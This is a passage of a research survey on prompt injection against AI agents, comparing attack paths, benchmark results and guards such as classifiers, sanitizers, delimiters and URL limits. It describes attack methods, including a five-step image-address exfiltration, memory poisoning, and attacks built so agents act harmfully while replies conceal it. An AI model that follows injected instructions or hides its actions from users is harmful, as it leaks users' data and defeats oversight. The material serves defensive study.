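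The largest comparison of direct and indirect injection is now old. The security company Gray Swan ran it in March and April 2025 as the Agent Red Teaming challenge, a public competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Almost 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts got an agent to violate its policy. The success rates below are shares of user sessions, and one session can contain many attempts.

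| Type of harm | Indirect | Direct | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a prohibited action | 36.8% | 4.2% | 15.9% |
| Leaking confidential data | 29.8% | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| Producing prohibited content | 15.9% | 4.8% | 8.9% |
| Adopting a conflicting objective | No figure | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| All types | 27.1% | 5.7% | 12.7% |

Indirect attacks succeeded more often than direct ones for every type of harm with figures for both, and the gap was largest for actions, where they succeeded almost nine times as often. This fits the idea that indirect injection is especially dangerous for agents with tools. But the overall success rates, 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones, do not isolate the effect of the path. Participants were encouraged to try both kinds of attack but chose which to use in each session, and they may have used indirect injection where they expected it to work.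 They also got immediate feedback and could keep revising their attacks, so skill and persistence affect both rates. In addition, the direct total includes conflicting objectives, while the indirect total does not.

The direct rate also seems to contradict LivePI, where plain requests under the user role always worked, but the two tests used different kinds of requests. In the 2025 challenge, the developer's policy explicitly forbade what the attacker wanted, so the model had a higher-ranked rule to follow. In LivePI, the attacker asked for things an owner might reasonably request, such as a small payment or a summary of the inbox. An attacker whose text is labeled as the user's can probably do the most damage in systems that restrict users least.

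Later results conflict on which kind of attack works better. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), a study of a six-agent system, reports success rates of 19% for direct attacks and 43% for attacks in tool results. In *SafeClawBench*, Tian, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the reverse, with rates of 20.8% for direct injection, 16.0% for indirect injection and 13.4% for attacks in tool results, which they count separately from indirect injection. Neither study used the same attacks for every path. The 2026 Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, another public competition, covered only indirect attacks, so its results can't be used to compare them with direct ones.

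### Skills, tool descriptions, memory and other agents

LivePI leaves out several paths on the map. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested skill files along with email and web pages, using 120 cases in five professions. Each case ran three times, and the majority result counted. The study also replaced OpenClaw, the program around the model, with either Nanobot, a lighter alternative, or NemoClaw, a version of OpenClaw with stricter limits on files and network access.

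| Program and model | Skill file | Email | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, average of five models | 75.5% | 60.5% | 43.0% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% |
| Nanobot, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% |
| NemoClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% |

On OpenClaw, skill files were the most dangerous path for all five models and web pages the least dangerous, which matches how much an agent is supposed to trust each. (Wei and colleagues' published averages, 69.4%, 60.5% and 38.4%, differ slightly because they count Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times.) With Nanobot, email was more dangerous than skill files by 12.5 points, or about five cases in 40. That is weak evidence about Nanobot in particular, but it is a reason not to assume that a ranking measured on one program will hold on another.

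The ranking can also change with the agent's task. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) counts only injections that reached the agent. In its tool-use tests, which used the older GPT-4o, injections were most effective in web pages and reviews. When an injection failed, the agent had usually ignored it rather than recognised and refused it, so a user would often get no warning of the attempt.

The best-controlled comparison involves tool descriptions. In *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026), the same instruction succeeded about 41% of the time through the tool channel. In the system message, it succeeded 49.7% of the time for one group of models and 56.5% for the other. With the instruction removed and the tools left in place, models never made the malicious call. When the malicious description was kept but presented as catalogue text for a tool the model couldn't call, success fell from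 53.3% to 25.5% for models built for agent work, and from 46.1% to 26.3% for general models. About half of the successes in these cases therefore depended on offering the model a usable tool along with the text. Removing a suspicious tool should help even if its description stays in the context.

Tian and colleagues found that models accepted attacks through memory more often than through any other path. Without added safety instructions, five models accepted 54.4% of attempts to poison memory. However, each kind of attack had its own 100 cases, so the memory cases may just have been easier for the attacker. The researchers had GPT-5.4 judge acceptance from what the models wrote. Across all six kinds of attack, the models accepted the attacker's goal in 28.0% of cases, but when the researchers ran matching cases with working tools in a sandbox, harm occurred in 4.1%.

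The written answers also did a poor job of predicting which cases would cause harm. Across the four sets of safety instructions that Tian and colleagues compared, the written answer for the same case had passed in 291 of the 347 harmful sandbox runs. Some disagreement is expected because the two tests used separate model calls and different prompts. Still, how dangerous a path looks can depend on whether researchers score what the agent writes or what it does.

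In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, attacks sent through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, less often than attacks through tool results but more often than direct attacks. Attacks designed to spread from one agent to the next succeeded 28% of the time and did the most damage when they worked. In this study too, the attacks differed between paths. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026), which studies attacks that persist in stored files, cautions against attributing differences between file formats to the format itself, because the number of cases, the tasks and the skills also varied.

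### Timing and inside knowledge

When the text arrives can matter as much as the path it takes. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), an injection in the first tool result succeeded in 12 of 20 trials (60%). The rate fell to 20% for the second result, 10% for the third and zero for the fourth and fifth. The model was GPT-4o-mini, which is small and old, so the figures may not apply to current agents. But if an agent usually reads email early in a task and web pages later, email could look like the more dangerous path just because it arrives earlier.

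Wei and colleagues found that a longer conversation had the opposite effect. In eight finance cases, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 50.0% of the time in ten-turn conversations and 77.5% of the time in 64-turn conversations. The two results are compatible. A long conversation gives the agent more ordinary work to connect the attack to, while an injection late in a chain of tool calls may arrive when the agent has nearly finished.

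The attackers in these experiments also know a lot. Zhao and colleagues picked their ten techniques from a catalogue of 77 after pilot runs, and they knew what the user would ask. Wei and colleagues repeatedly refined their attacks against leading models and wrote emails that appeared to come from the user's colleagues. This preparation probably helps explain why email attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in their tests but 2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 in LivePI, though the models and scoring also differ.

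Wei and colleagues tested one piece of this inside knowledge. In eight cases, the agent leaked all 40 planted secrets when the workspace identified colleagues by name and the emails used matching names. When job titles replaced the names, it leaked 19. An outsider who doesn't know who works with the victim would probably succeed less often than the published email rates suggest. Someone who has already broken into a colleague's mailbox would have both the names and a genuine address.

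## Experiments on guards that read incoming text

Most of the success rates in the last section are for agents without an added guard. Input-side guards are the easiest kind to add, and researchers have tested five main ways to build them.

### How the guards work

The mailbox example shows how they differ. The agent has fetched three unread emails to summarize, and in one of them a stranger asks it to forward a login code.

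A classifier is a small model trained on examples of injections and ordinary text. It scores each tool result, and if the score passes a threshold, the program drops the result or stops the task. If the mail tool returns all three emails as one result, dropping it also loses the colleague's message about the meeting.

With delimiters, the program keeps every email but puts special symbols around the tool result and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. Like role labels, these symbols are in the same stream as the stranger's text, so the model may still follow instructions in that text.

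A program can also repeat the user's request after each tool result. The request for a summary is then the last thing the model reads before it decides what to do.

A sanitizer is a second language model that rewrites the tool result. It reads the user's request and the emails, then returns a copy of the emails with instructions unrelated to the request removed. Unlike a classifier that reads only the emails, it can judge whether the text is relevant to the task. An injection could still mislead it, because it is a language model too.

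Field extraction keeps only the data a task needs. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) have the model state in advance what data it expects from a tool call, and its format and limits. For example, a date might have to follow a fixed pattern, and an age might have to be between 0 and 120. When the result arrives, the model extracts the matching data and the program discards the rest. An agent that looks up a contact's email address therefore never reads the comments field, where an attacker might have left instructions.

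Extraction is less useful for summarizing an email, because the agent needs the whole text. For such cases, Yu and colleagues add a second step. They show the text to the model and check whether it proposes a tool call. If it does, they ask the model to remove whatever prompted the call.

### The comparison on AgentDojo

Bhagwatkar and colleagues used AgentDojo to compare several of these guards with other designs. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the results are more useful for comparing guards than for estimating the risk to a current agent.

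| Guard | Position | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Classifier | Input | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Repeated request | Input | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Delimiters | Input | 71.7% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| Tool filter | Action | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| MELON | Action | 68.0% | 32.9% | 1.0% |
| MELON-Aug | Action | 76.3% | 52.5% | 1.3% |
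| PromptArmor | Input | No figure | 68.7% | 0.5% |
| CaMeL | Whole design | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |
| Minimizer | Action | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | Input | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Minimizer and sanitizer | Action and input | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |

The minimizer is the "Tool-Input Firewall" described earlier, which filters outgoing arguments. The tool filter has the model choose the tools it needs before reading any untrusted text. MELON re-runs the agent's steps to find suspicious tool calls. PromptArmor uses a language model to find injections and then deletes them. CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that plans actions.

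The sanitizer had the best overall results. Both it and CaMeL stopped every attack, but agents completed about 20 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks with the sanitizer. The classifier stopped most attacks but halved the share of ordinary tasks completed. Repeating the request halved the attack success rate with no measurable downside, so it is a sensible addition, but it is not enough protection for an agent that can move money.

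The rows come from more than one experiment. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce MELON, MELON-Aug, PromptArmor and CaMeL, so they copied those rows from earlier papers. The rows for the classifier, repeated request, delimiters and tool filter also appear to be copied, because their figures for utility under attack, including the margins of error, match results published in 2024 for the smaller original version of AgentDojo. The unguarded agent's two figures under attack also match the 2024 results.

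The paper's appendix has a fairer comparison, in which the team ran the guards themselves against a different standard attack.

| Guard | Benign utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 34.2% |
| Classifier | 40.5% | 14.0% |
| Repeated request | 81.5% | 23.7% |
| Delimiters | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 13.4% |
| Sanitizer | 67.7% | Under 0.1% |
| Minimizer and sanitizer | 58.4% | 0.2% |

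The sanitizer is still clearly the most effective, but delimiters now do better than repeating the request. The sanitizer's benign utility is 67.7% here and 74.1% in the main comparison, and the paper does not explain the difference. These percentages give each of the four suites equal weight. Weighting the suites by number of cases would lower the unguarded agent's attack success from 34.2% to about 23%, because attacks succeed least often in Workspace, the largest suite.

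The sanitizer may not be responsible for all of the drop in task completion seen when it is in use. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine user tasks that the agent completed less reliably with the sanitizer in place. The sanitizer had removed something the agent needed in two of them, but in the other seven the agent made a mistake even though the information was still there. The sanitizer adds a model call to every tool result, but the whole test on the banking and Slack suites took 3,348 seconds, compared with 8,417 for CaMeL.

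### Flawed benchmarks and weak attacks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues do not treat their near-perfect scores as proof of safety, because the benchmark flaws mentioned earlier can make even a weak guard look effective.

In some AgentDojo tasks, the attacker's text replaces information the user needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent cannot complete the task even if it ignores the attack. In other tasks, the scoring is too strict. In one, the agent must send a colleague a summary, but even a correct summary fails if the agent also sends the colleague another message. Fixing such problems raised the unguarded agent's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.

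Agent Security Bench, another of the four benchmarks they used, has a more serious flaw. It adds the attacker's tools to the set the agent has selected and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. The benchmark also gives full marks for calling the right tools, in any order and with any result, so a model can earn a perfect score by calling every tool at every step. InjecAgent, a third benchmark, does not measure utility, so it cannot show how much a guard reduces it.

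Attacks succeeded 16.3% of the time against the sanitizer on the original Agent Security Bench, so the paper's summary overstates the results in claiming that the firewalls achieve perfect security on all four benchmarks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the successful attacks to attack tools that do something harmless, which there is no reason for the sanitizer to remove.

The researchers then tried stronger attacks on AgentDojo's Slack suite. The attack success rate rose from zero to 30.0% against the sanitizer and reached 75.5% against PromptArmor, whose published rate on the full benchmark was 0.5%. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models and also found that defences that stop nearly all attacks in fixed tests often fail against an adaptive attacker.

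A low score on a fixed test is therefore best treated as a minimum requirement. It shows that a guard handles attacks already in circulation, which has some value because most injections on the public web are crude copies of a few templates.

### Why classifiers raise false alarms

The classifier in the AgentDojo comparison halved the agent's utility because it often mistook ordinary tool results for attacks. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) measured this problem in 15 classifiers.

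Liu ran the correct tool calls for every AgentDojo task without an attacker or a language model, so every result was certain to be harmless. Liu did the same for τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu then planted standard attacks in the data and ran the calls again to find which results the attacks had changed. A third set of data came from BIPIA, an older benchmark with injections in emails, tables and programming answers.

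The table shows six of the classifiers. The "false alarms" and "tasks blocked" columns show how each classifier handles harmless AgentDojo results at its default threshold. A task counts as blocked if the classifier flags any of its results. The last three columns give the share of injections caught when the threshold allows only 1% false alarms.

| Classifier | False alarms | Tasks blocked | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
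|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M (2025) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor (2026) | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender (2026) | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues used ProtectAI v2, an especially poor classifier for AgentDojo, and their result reflects that choice. The newer classifiers are much better. Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on AgentDojo and caught most of the attacks on both agent benchmarks.

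False alarms often have nothing to do with instructions. For example, PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a password change. Format causes some false alarms, since tool results look more like database records than prose. Removing the field names from AgentDojo results cut PIGuard's false alarm rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, with little effect on how many attacks it caught at the default threshold.

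A classifier's success on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its success on another. PIGuard came first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 BIPIA examples, though not on the attacks Liu used in the main test. They had also trained it on most of the attack sentences that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of these familiar attacks and 55.8% of the unfamiliar ones, so the training did not help. Liu concludes that classifiers learn the form of their training examples more than a general idea of an injection.

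Liu also asked two general language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, whether each tool result tried to make the agent do something the user had not requested. The models caught 54–78% of the injections on the two agent benchmarks at a 1% false-alarm rate, fewer than the best classifiers did. Giving the Sheltron classifier the user's request made it catch fewer injections at the same false-alarm rate, though its developers may not have trained it to use one.

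### Rare attacks and repeated attempts

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but real injections are rare. Suppose an organisation's agents read 10,000 tool results a day, five of which contain injections. The guard checks 9,995 harmless results and wrongly flags

9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100

of them. Even if it catches all five injections, only 5 of about 105 alarms are real, or just under 5%. If every alarm stops a task, the guard interrupts about 20 legitimate tasks for each attack it prevents. If a person reviews the alarms instead, that person will soon expect them to be false. To get one real injection for every false alarm, the guard would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%.

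*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this problem in live use. The team collected about 1.15 million suspicious pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The agent's classifier had flagged about 603,000 of them, and the others matched suspicious phrases. The team removed duplicates and had three stronger models judge each remaining page. The models confirmed injections on 58,036. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those, only about one in ten of its alarms would have been real by this test.

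Misses add up too. If a guard misses 2% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87%. An attacker can send 100 emails at almost no cost. At the sanitizer's measured miss rate of 0.47%, the chance is still about 38%.

An injection that gets past the guard may still fail, because the agent may ignore it. If the agent follows one in ten of the injections that the guard misses, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls from 87% to about 18%. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent, but a guard may treat identical copies of an email the same way. Even so, a miss rate that looks small in a table may be too high for an agent that anyone can email.

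### The price of extracting fields

Yu and colleagues tested field extraction together with the check for unwanted tool calls on three open models. The results below are for two of those models under the strongest of three standard AgentDojo attacks.

| Guard | gpt-oss-120b: benign utility | gpt-oss-120b: attack success | Qwen3-32B: benign utility | Qwen3-32B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
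| None | 61.9% | 26.5% | 83.5% | 29.8% |
| Classifier | 39.2% | 4.1% | 37.1% | 6.3% |
| Delimiters | 70.1% | 23.3% | 80.4% | 25.1% |
| Repeated request | 69.1% | 14.8% | 77.3% | 16.9% |
| Extraction, then check | 48.5% | 0.5% | 45.4% | 0.1% |

Extraction almost eliminated successful attacks, but the agent on Qwen3-32B completed little more than half as many ordinary tasks as it did without extraction. On the third model, Llama 3.1 70B, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 49.5% to 28.9%.

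Much of the loss on Qwen3-32B came from the second step, which often removed harmless text that the task required. With extraction alone, and the whole conversation available to help it choose the right fields, Qwen3-32B completed 72.2% of ordinary tasks, with an average attack success rate of 0.7% (about 0.9% excluding runs without an attack). Extraction alone therefore seems better for a capable model, at least against these fixed attacks. The weaker Llama model did worse when it received the whole conversation, perhaps because the extra text confused it.

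The method also has a weakness that a better model may not fix. If the user wants to pay a doctor and the agent looks up the doctor's address, an attacker can put a false address in the field where the agent expects the real one. The false address has the correct format and the agent calls only the tool the user wanted, so the method would miss the attack, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. It would miss the false account number in the earlier invoice example for the same reason.

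### Current models as guards

A developer could skip the specialised classifier and ask a leading model whether a page contains an injection. Chen and colleagues tested this in *BrowseSafe++*, mostly with injections from live websites. They kept each injection unchanged, rewrote the page around it to protect privacy, and made a second copy without the injection. The test therefore has as many clean pages as attacked ones, which makes it possible to calculate the share of injections each model caught:

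share caught = 2 × accuracy − 100% + false-alarm rate

On HTML pages, GPT-6 Astra had an accuracy of 91.1% and a false-alarm rate of 14.3%, so it caught about 97% of the injections.

| Detector | Injections caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 80% | 4.0% |

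The leading models detect injections well but often flag ordinary pages by mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 raises far fewer false alarms but misses about one injection in five. BrowseSafe-Guard is a classifier with only 0.8 billion parameters, trained on other pages from the same collection. It costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, while the leading models cost between $19 and $181.

These results probably overstate how well the detectors work. GPT-5.5 was one of the three models used to label which pages contained an injection, so the benchmark leaves out many injections that such models would miss. BrowseSafe-Guard has the same advantage that PIGuard had on BIPIA, because its training and test pages come from the same source. Its false-alarm rate rises to 7.4% when the pages are in Markdown, a simpler text format, so a developer would need to test it in the format the agent reads.

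In the same study, Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to carry out tasks on the attacked pages and, in a separate call, to say whether each page contained an injection. When a model followed an injection, it recognised that injection in the separate call 74% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 both recognised and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, compared with 2% for GPT-5.5. A developer can therefore protect an agent better by adding a separate check, even one that uses the same model, if the false alarms are tolerable.

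### Where these guards are most useful

Classifiers are easy to add because the developer does not have to change the agent, retrain its model or write rules for what each user may do. Delimiters and a repeated request add only a few words to the context. Input-side guards are therefore practical for a general assistant, whose developer cannot list every legitimate action in advance.

Guards that read incoming text can also protect an answer when the agent calls no tool. When an injection makes the agent report a $500 invoice as $50, as in the earlier example, or recommend a hotel because of text on that hotel's page, there is no suspicious call to block and the answer looks normal. Removing the injection before the model reads it is the most direct way to prevent this harm.

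The evidence that classifiers provide such protection is mixed. On BIPIA, Sheltron caught 87% of the injections meant to change how the agent answered the user's question. One of the general language models that Liu tested caught only 1% of them, possibly because Liu's prompt asked about actions. Injections that asked for an unrelated but harmless task were even harder to detect. Apart from PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA data, no detector caught more than 39% of them.

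False alarms matter less on paths that the program reads only occasionally. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a detector on 503 tools, 377 of which have injected descriptions. With Qwen3-14B as its model, the detector missed 3.5% of the injected tools and wrongly flagged 12.7% of the harmless ones. That false-alarm rate would be too high for email, but here it means someone would have to review about 16 tools before installation. The results depend heavily on the model, and the same detector missed 98% of injected tools when it ran on the older Vicuna-7B.

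### Guards in combination

Each of these guards misses something, which is a reason to combine them. *Defense Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 guards alone and in combinations of up to four, using AgentDojo and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without a guard, the agent completed 80.0% of ordinary tasks and attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time. Combining delimiters with a tool filter reduced attack success to 0.4%, and the agent still completed 77.5% of ordinary tasks. One four-guard combination stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks.

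Three of those four guards changed text, and they interfered with one another. One marked untrusted text by adding symbols to every word, including the number that identified a file, so the agent asked for a file that did not exist. In another task, the marking made a short title long enough for the next guard to check, and that guard mistook part of the title for a command and deleted it. The researchers traced 30 of the combination's 38 failures to such interactions. Keeping a record of where each cleaned piece of text came from raised task completion from 5% to 35%, still less than half the unguarded agent's rate.

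The researchers also ran some combinations on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model. With no guard, attacks succeeded in about 2 of 240 attempts (0.8%). Delimiters with a tool filter reduced this to zero but lowered benign utility by 15 percentage points. AgentDojo's standard attacks are now too weak against such a model to show much benefit from a guard, but the loss of benign utility is still easy to measure.

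Combining guards can limit the loss of benign utility if designers test the parts together. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) combines a check on tool results with checks on actions and on messages between agents. In tests on six benchmarks with agents running on GPT-5.6-Terra, Grok-4.3 and Muse-Glimmer-30B, the combination reduced overall attack success by 71.5–86.3%. Benign utility stayed within the range expected from the unguarded agents, though that range allows for a small loss. The reduction is for the whole system, so the check on tool results can account for only part of it.

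In the *Defense Composer* experiments, more guards did not give more protection against attacks designed for a particular combination of guards. Such attacks succeeded 8% of the time against delimiters with a tool filter, and equally often against the four-guard combination that had stopped every fixed attack.

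## Experiments on guards that check the reply

If an injection gets past the input-side guard and the agent follows it, a guard can still check the reply. A reply classifier classifies the meaning of the reply as acceptable or not before the user sees it. A display limit restricts what the application does with the reply regardless of its meaning, such as which images it loads, which links it opens and which sites the page may contact.

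### How a displayed reply carries data out

The address of an image can carry data out of a reply, as in EchoLeak. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly keep logs of the addresses people request. The leak takes five steps:

1. The agent reads a stranger's text while it has access to the user's private data.
2. The text leads the model to include an image in its reply. The image's address points to the stranger's server and contains the private data.
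3. The application displays the reply and finds an image to load.
4. The user's browser requests the image's address.
5. The stranger reads the data in the server's log.

After step 3, an ordinary link leaks data only if someone clicks it or a chat service fetches a preview, as in the Slack demonstration. The link there was in a tool call, but it can be in the reply itself when a user talks to an agent through a chat app. PromptArmor, a security company that shares its name with a guard in the previous section, reports that OpenClaw is exposed to this leak by default when people use it through Telegram. Developers can sometimes turn previews off, and Willison (2024) noted that apps posting to Slack have a setting for this.

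A display limit stops the leak at step 4. It only checks the address against a rule about which addresses the browser may request, so it works regardless of the injection's wording or language, even when the model fully follows the injected instructions.

### Limits on images, links and sites

The simplest rule is a list of permitted sites. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft blocked images in Bing Chat in May 2023 with a content security policy, which tells the browser what a page may load. Reddy and Gujral recommend blocking everything by default and permitting only the sites the application needs. EchoLeak showed that attackers can get around such a list by misusing a service on it.

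A list of trusted sites suits an office assistant better than an agent that browses the web. OpenAI notes that a trusted site may redirect the request to an untrusted one, and that a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

OpenAI's Safe Url therefore checks the exact address instead of the site. A separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations or accounts, keeps an index of addresses it finds on the public web. The agent can automatically load any address in the index, because an address that is already public is unlikely to contain this user's secrets. The address of a news article would pass, but the same address with the user's login code added would not. Any other address leads to the confirmation request or block described earlier. This will probably affect some harmless new pages and private links.

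The check covers only data in the address. A page that passes can still contain false information or another injection. Embrace The Red describes the leak as harder to exploit now but not solved.

A display limit also protects only the programs that use it. Embrace The Red reported the image leak to OpenAI in early 2023. OpenAI added its first link checks that December, but its macOS and iOS apps lacked them for a time. OpenAI now applies its Safe Url check to page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research.

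The same kind of rule becomes an action-side guard when the agent itself opens a page. According to Willison (2026), Claude's page-fetching tool was designed to open only exact addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned. The researcher Ayush Paul found a hole in this rule and used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed the hole. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode, which Willison also describes, limits outgoing requests more broadly.

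*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compared a site list with warnings given to the model. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a secret in its context and a tool for web requests. The user asked it to summarize a page containing an injection. With no guard, the secret leaked in all 30 runs. It still leaked in 67% of runs when the system message told the model to ignore instructions from web content, in 100% with delimiters around the page, and in 57% with both. With the site list, the agent attempted the leak in every run, but the program blocked every request.

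The researchers chose an attacker's site that was clearly not on the list, so the perfect score was almost guaranteed. They acknowledge that an attacker could use a compromised legitimate site instead. The experiment does show that the rule still worked even when the model obeyed the attacker every time.

### Classifiers that read the reply

A display limit cannot stop a reply that misleads the user in plain text. A classifier might, and Uber uses one in its customer-facing agents. In *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), a language model receives lists of what a particular agent is meant to do and what it must not do. The model reads each reply and each user request and answers "allow" or "block".

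The researchers tested it on labelled requests and replies for four simulated agents. With only a general description of the agent, the model wrongly approved 25.0% of the messages it should have blocked. A refined list of permitted behaviour reduced this to 4.7%, and the model wrongly blocked 3.6% of acceptable messages. With only a list of forbidden behaviour, it wrongly approved 49.0% of the messages it should have blocked. The model produces a single token per call, which keeps the median time to 19–25 milliseconds.

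These error rates combine requests and replies, so they don't show how accurately the model classifies replies alone. Pal and colleagues also did not test indirect injection, and the guard does not inspect the agent's intermediate actions. In the mailbox example, the summary would contain nothing for the classifier to block, even if the agent had just forwarded the login code.

Lan and colleagues found the same problem in their main experiment. The agent sent data to the attacker in 423 of 480 runs, and in 95% of those the reply looked harmless. In 120 runs with clean pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server.

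### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

A public competition tested whether attackers could deliberately produce such harmless-looking replies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which offered $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers asked vendors to turn off their added filters, so these rates are for the models without those guards.

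In 32 of the scenarios, an attack had to pass two tests. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the reply concealed it. Seven scenarios used only the first test and two used only the second.

In one scenario, a user asks an agent whether there are any urgent emails. The attacker wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Every statement in the reply can be true, so a guard would need access to the mailbox to detect the omission.

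Every model was vulnerable to some attacks that met these rules, so a normal reply does not prove that the agent behaved properly. The judge was given the attacker's goal, which a guard in a working product would not have. However, the judge's standard for concealment was not always strict. In one coding scenario, the reply could mention the harmful command if it presented the command as routine maintenance. A guard that compared the reply with the user's request might have flagged such a reply.

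The competition does not show how often attacks reveal themselves, because its rules rewarded hidden attacks. The success rate is roughly the product of two rates:

success rate ≈ rate of harmful actions × share of those actions that the reply concealed

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that is about 16% × 53%, or 8.5%. Across the models, the second figure ranged from about 24% to 53%. These results don't establish that a reply classifier could catch the rest, because participants saw each reply before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and some scenarios required the reply to mislead the user in a particular way as well as conceal the attack.

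Participants also saw the whole earlier conversation and knew which action they needed, so outsiders would probably succeed less often. But attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. When researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks, those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. Of all the replayed attacks, 16% succeeded on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

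### How often attacks stay hidden

Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, measured concealment more directly. They ran existing attacks on all 949 AgentDojo cases and counted a successful attack as covert if the reply revealed nothing about the attacker's task. GPT-4o judged the replies, and the researchers compared samples of its judgements with those made by a second model and by people. The following counts, calculated from their published rates, are for agents with no added guard.

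| Model | Successful attacks | Covert | Share covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 576 | 376 | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 637 | 163 | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 423 | 121 | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 451 | 337 | 75% |
| All four | 2,087 | 997 | 48% |

About half of the successful attacks therefore left something in the reply that a classifier or an attentive user could have noticed. The share depends heavily on the mix of attacks. Gemini did not face one of the four attacks, which was usually visible in the other models' replies. Excluding that attack, the covert share ranges from 42% to 75%. All four models are also fairly old, so the figures may not apply to current agents.

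The researchers then designed an attack to stay hidden. It succeeded covertly in 18–38% of all cases, depending on the model, compared with 10–35% for the best existing attack. Of the new attack's successes, 47–80% were covert. When the researchers added a check on each tool call, the attack succeeded much less often, but 74–96% of its remaining successes were covert. A reply classifier may therefore add little protection against attacks that a tool-call check misses.

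### One check before the reply

A classifier can detect more if it reads the agent's whole record, including tool calls and results, along with the reply. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a family of guard models that do this. The program records what the agent does, holds the finished reply until the guard has judged the record, and then delivers or blocks the reply.

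The paper gives three reasons for checking just before the reply. A long task can involve dozens or hundreds of tool calls, and checking before each one would add up to a long delay. Agent programs differ in where they let developers attach a guard, but the common ones allow a check at this point. The full record can also reveal a danger that no single step shows. This last reason is the weakest, because a guard that checks each call can also read all the earlier steps.

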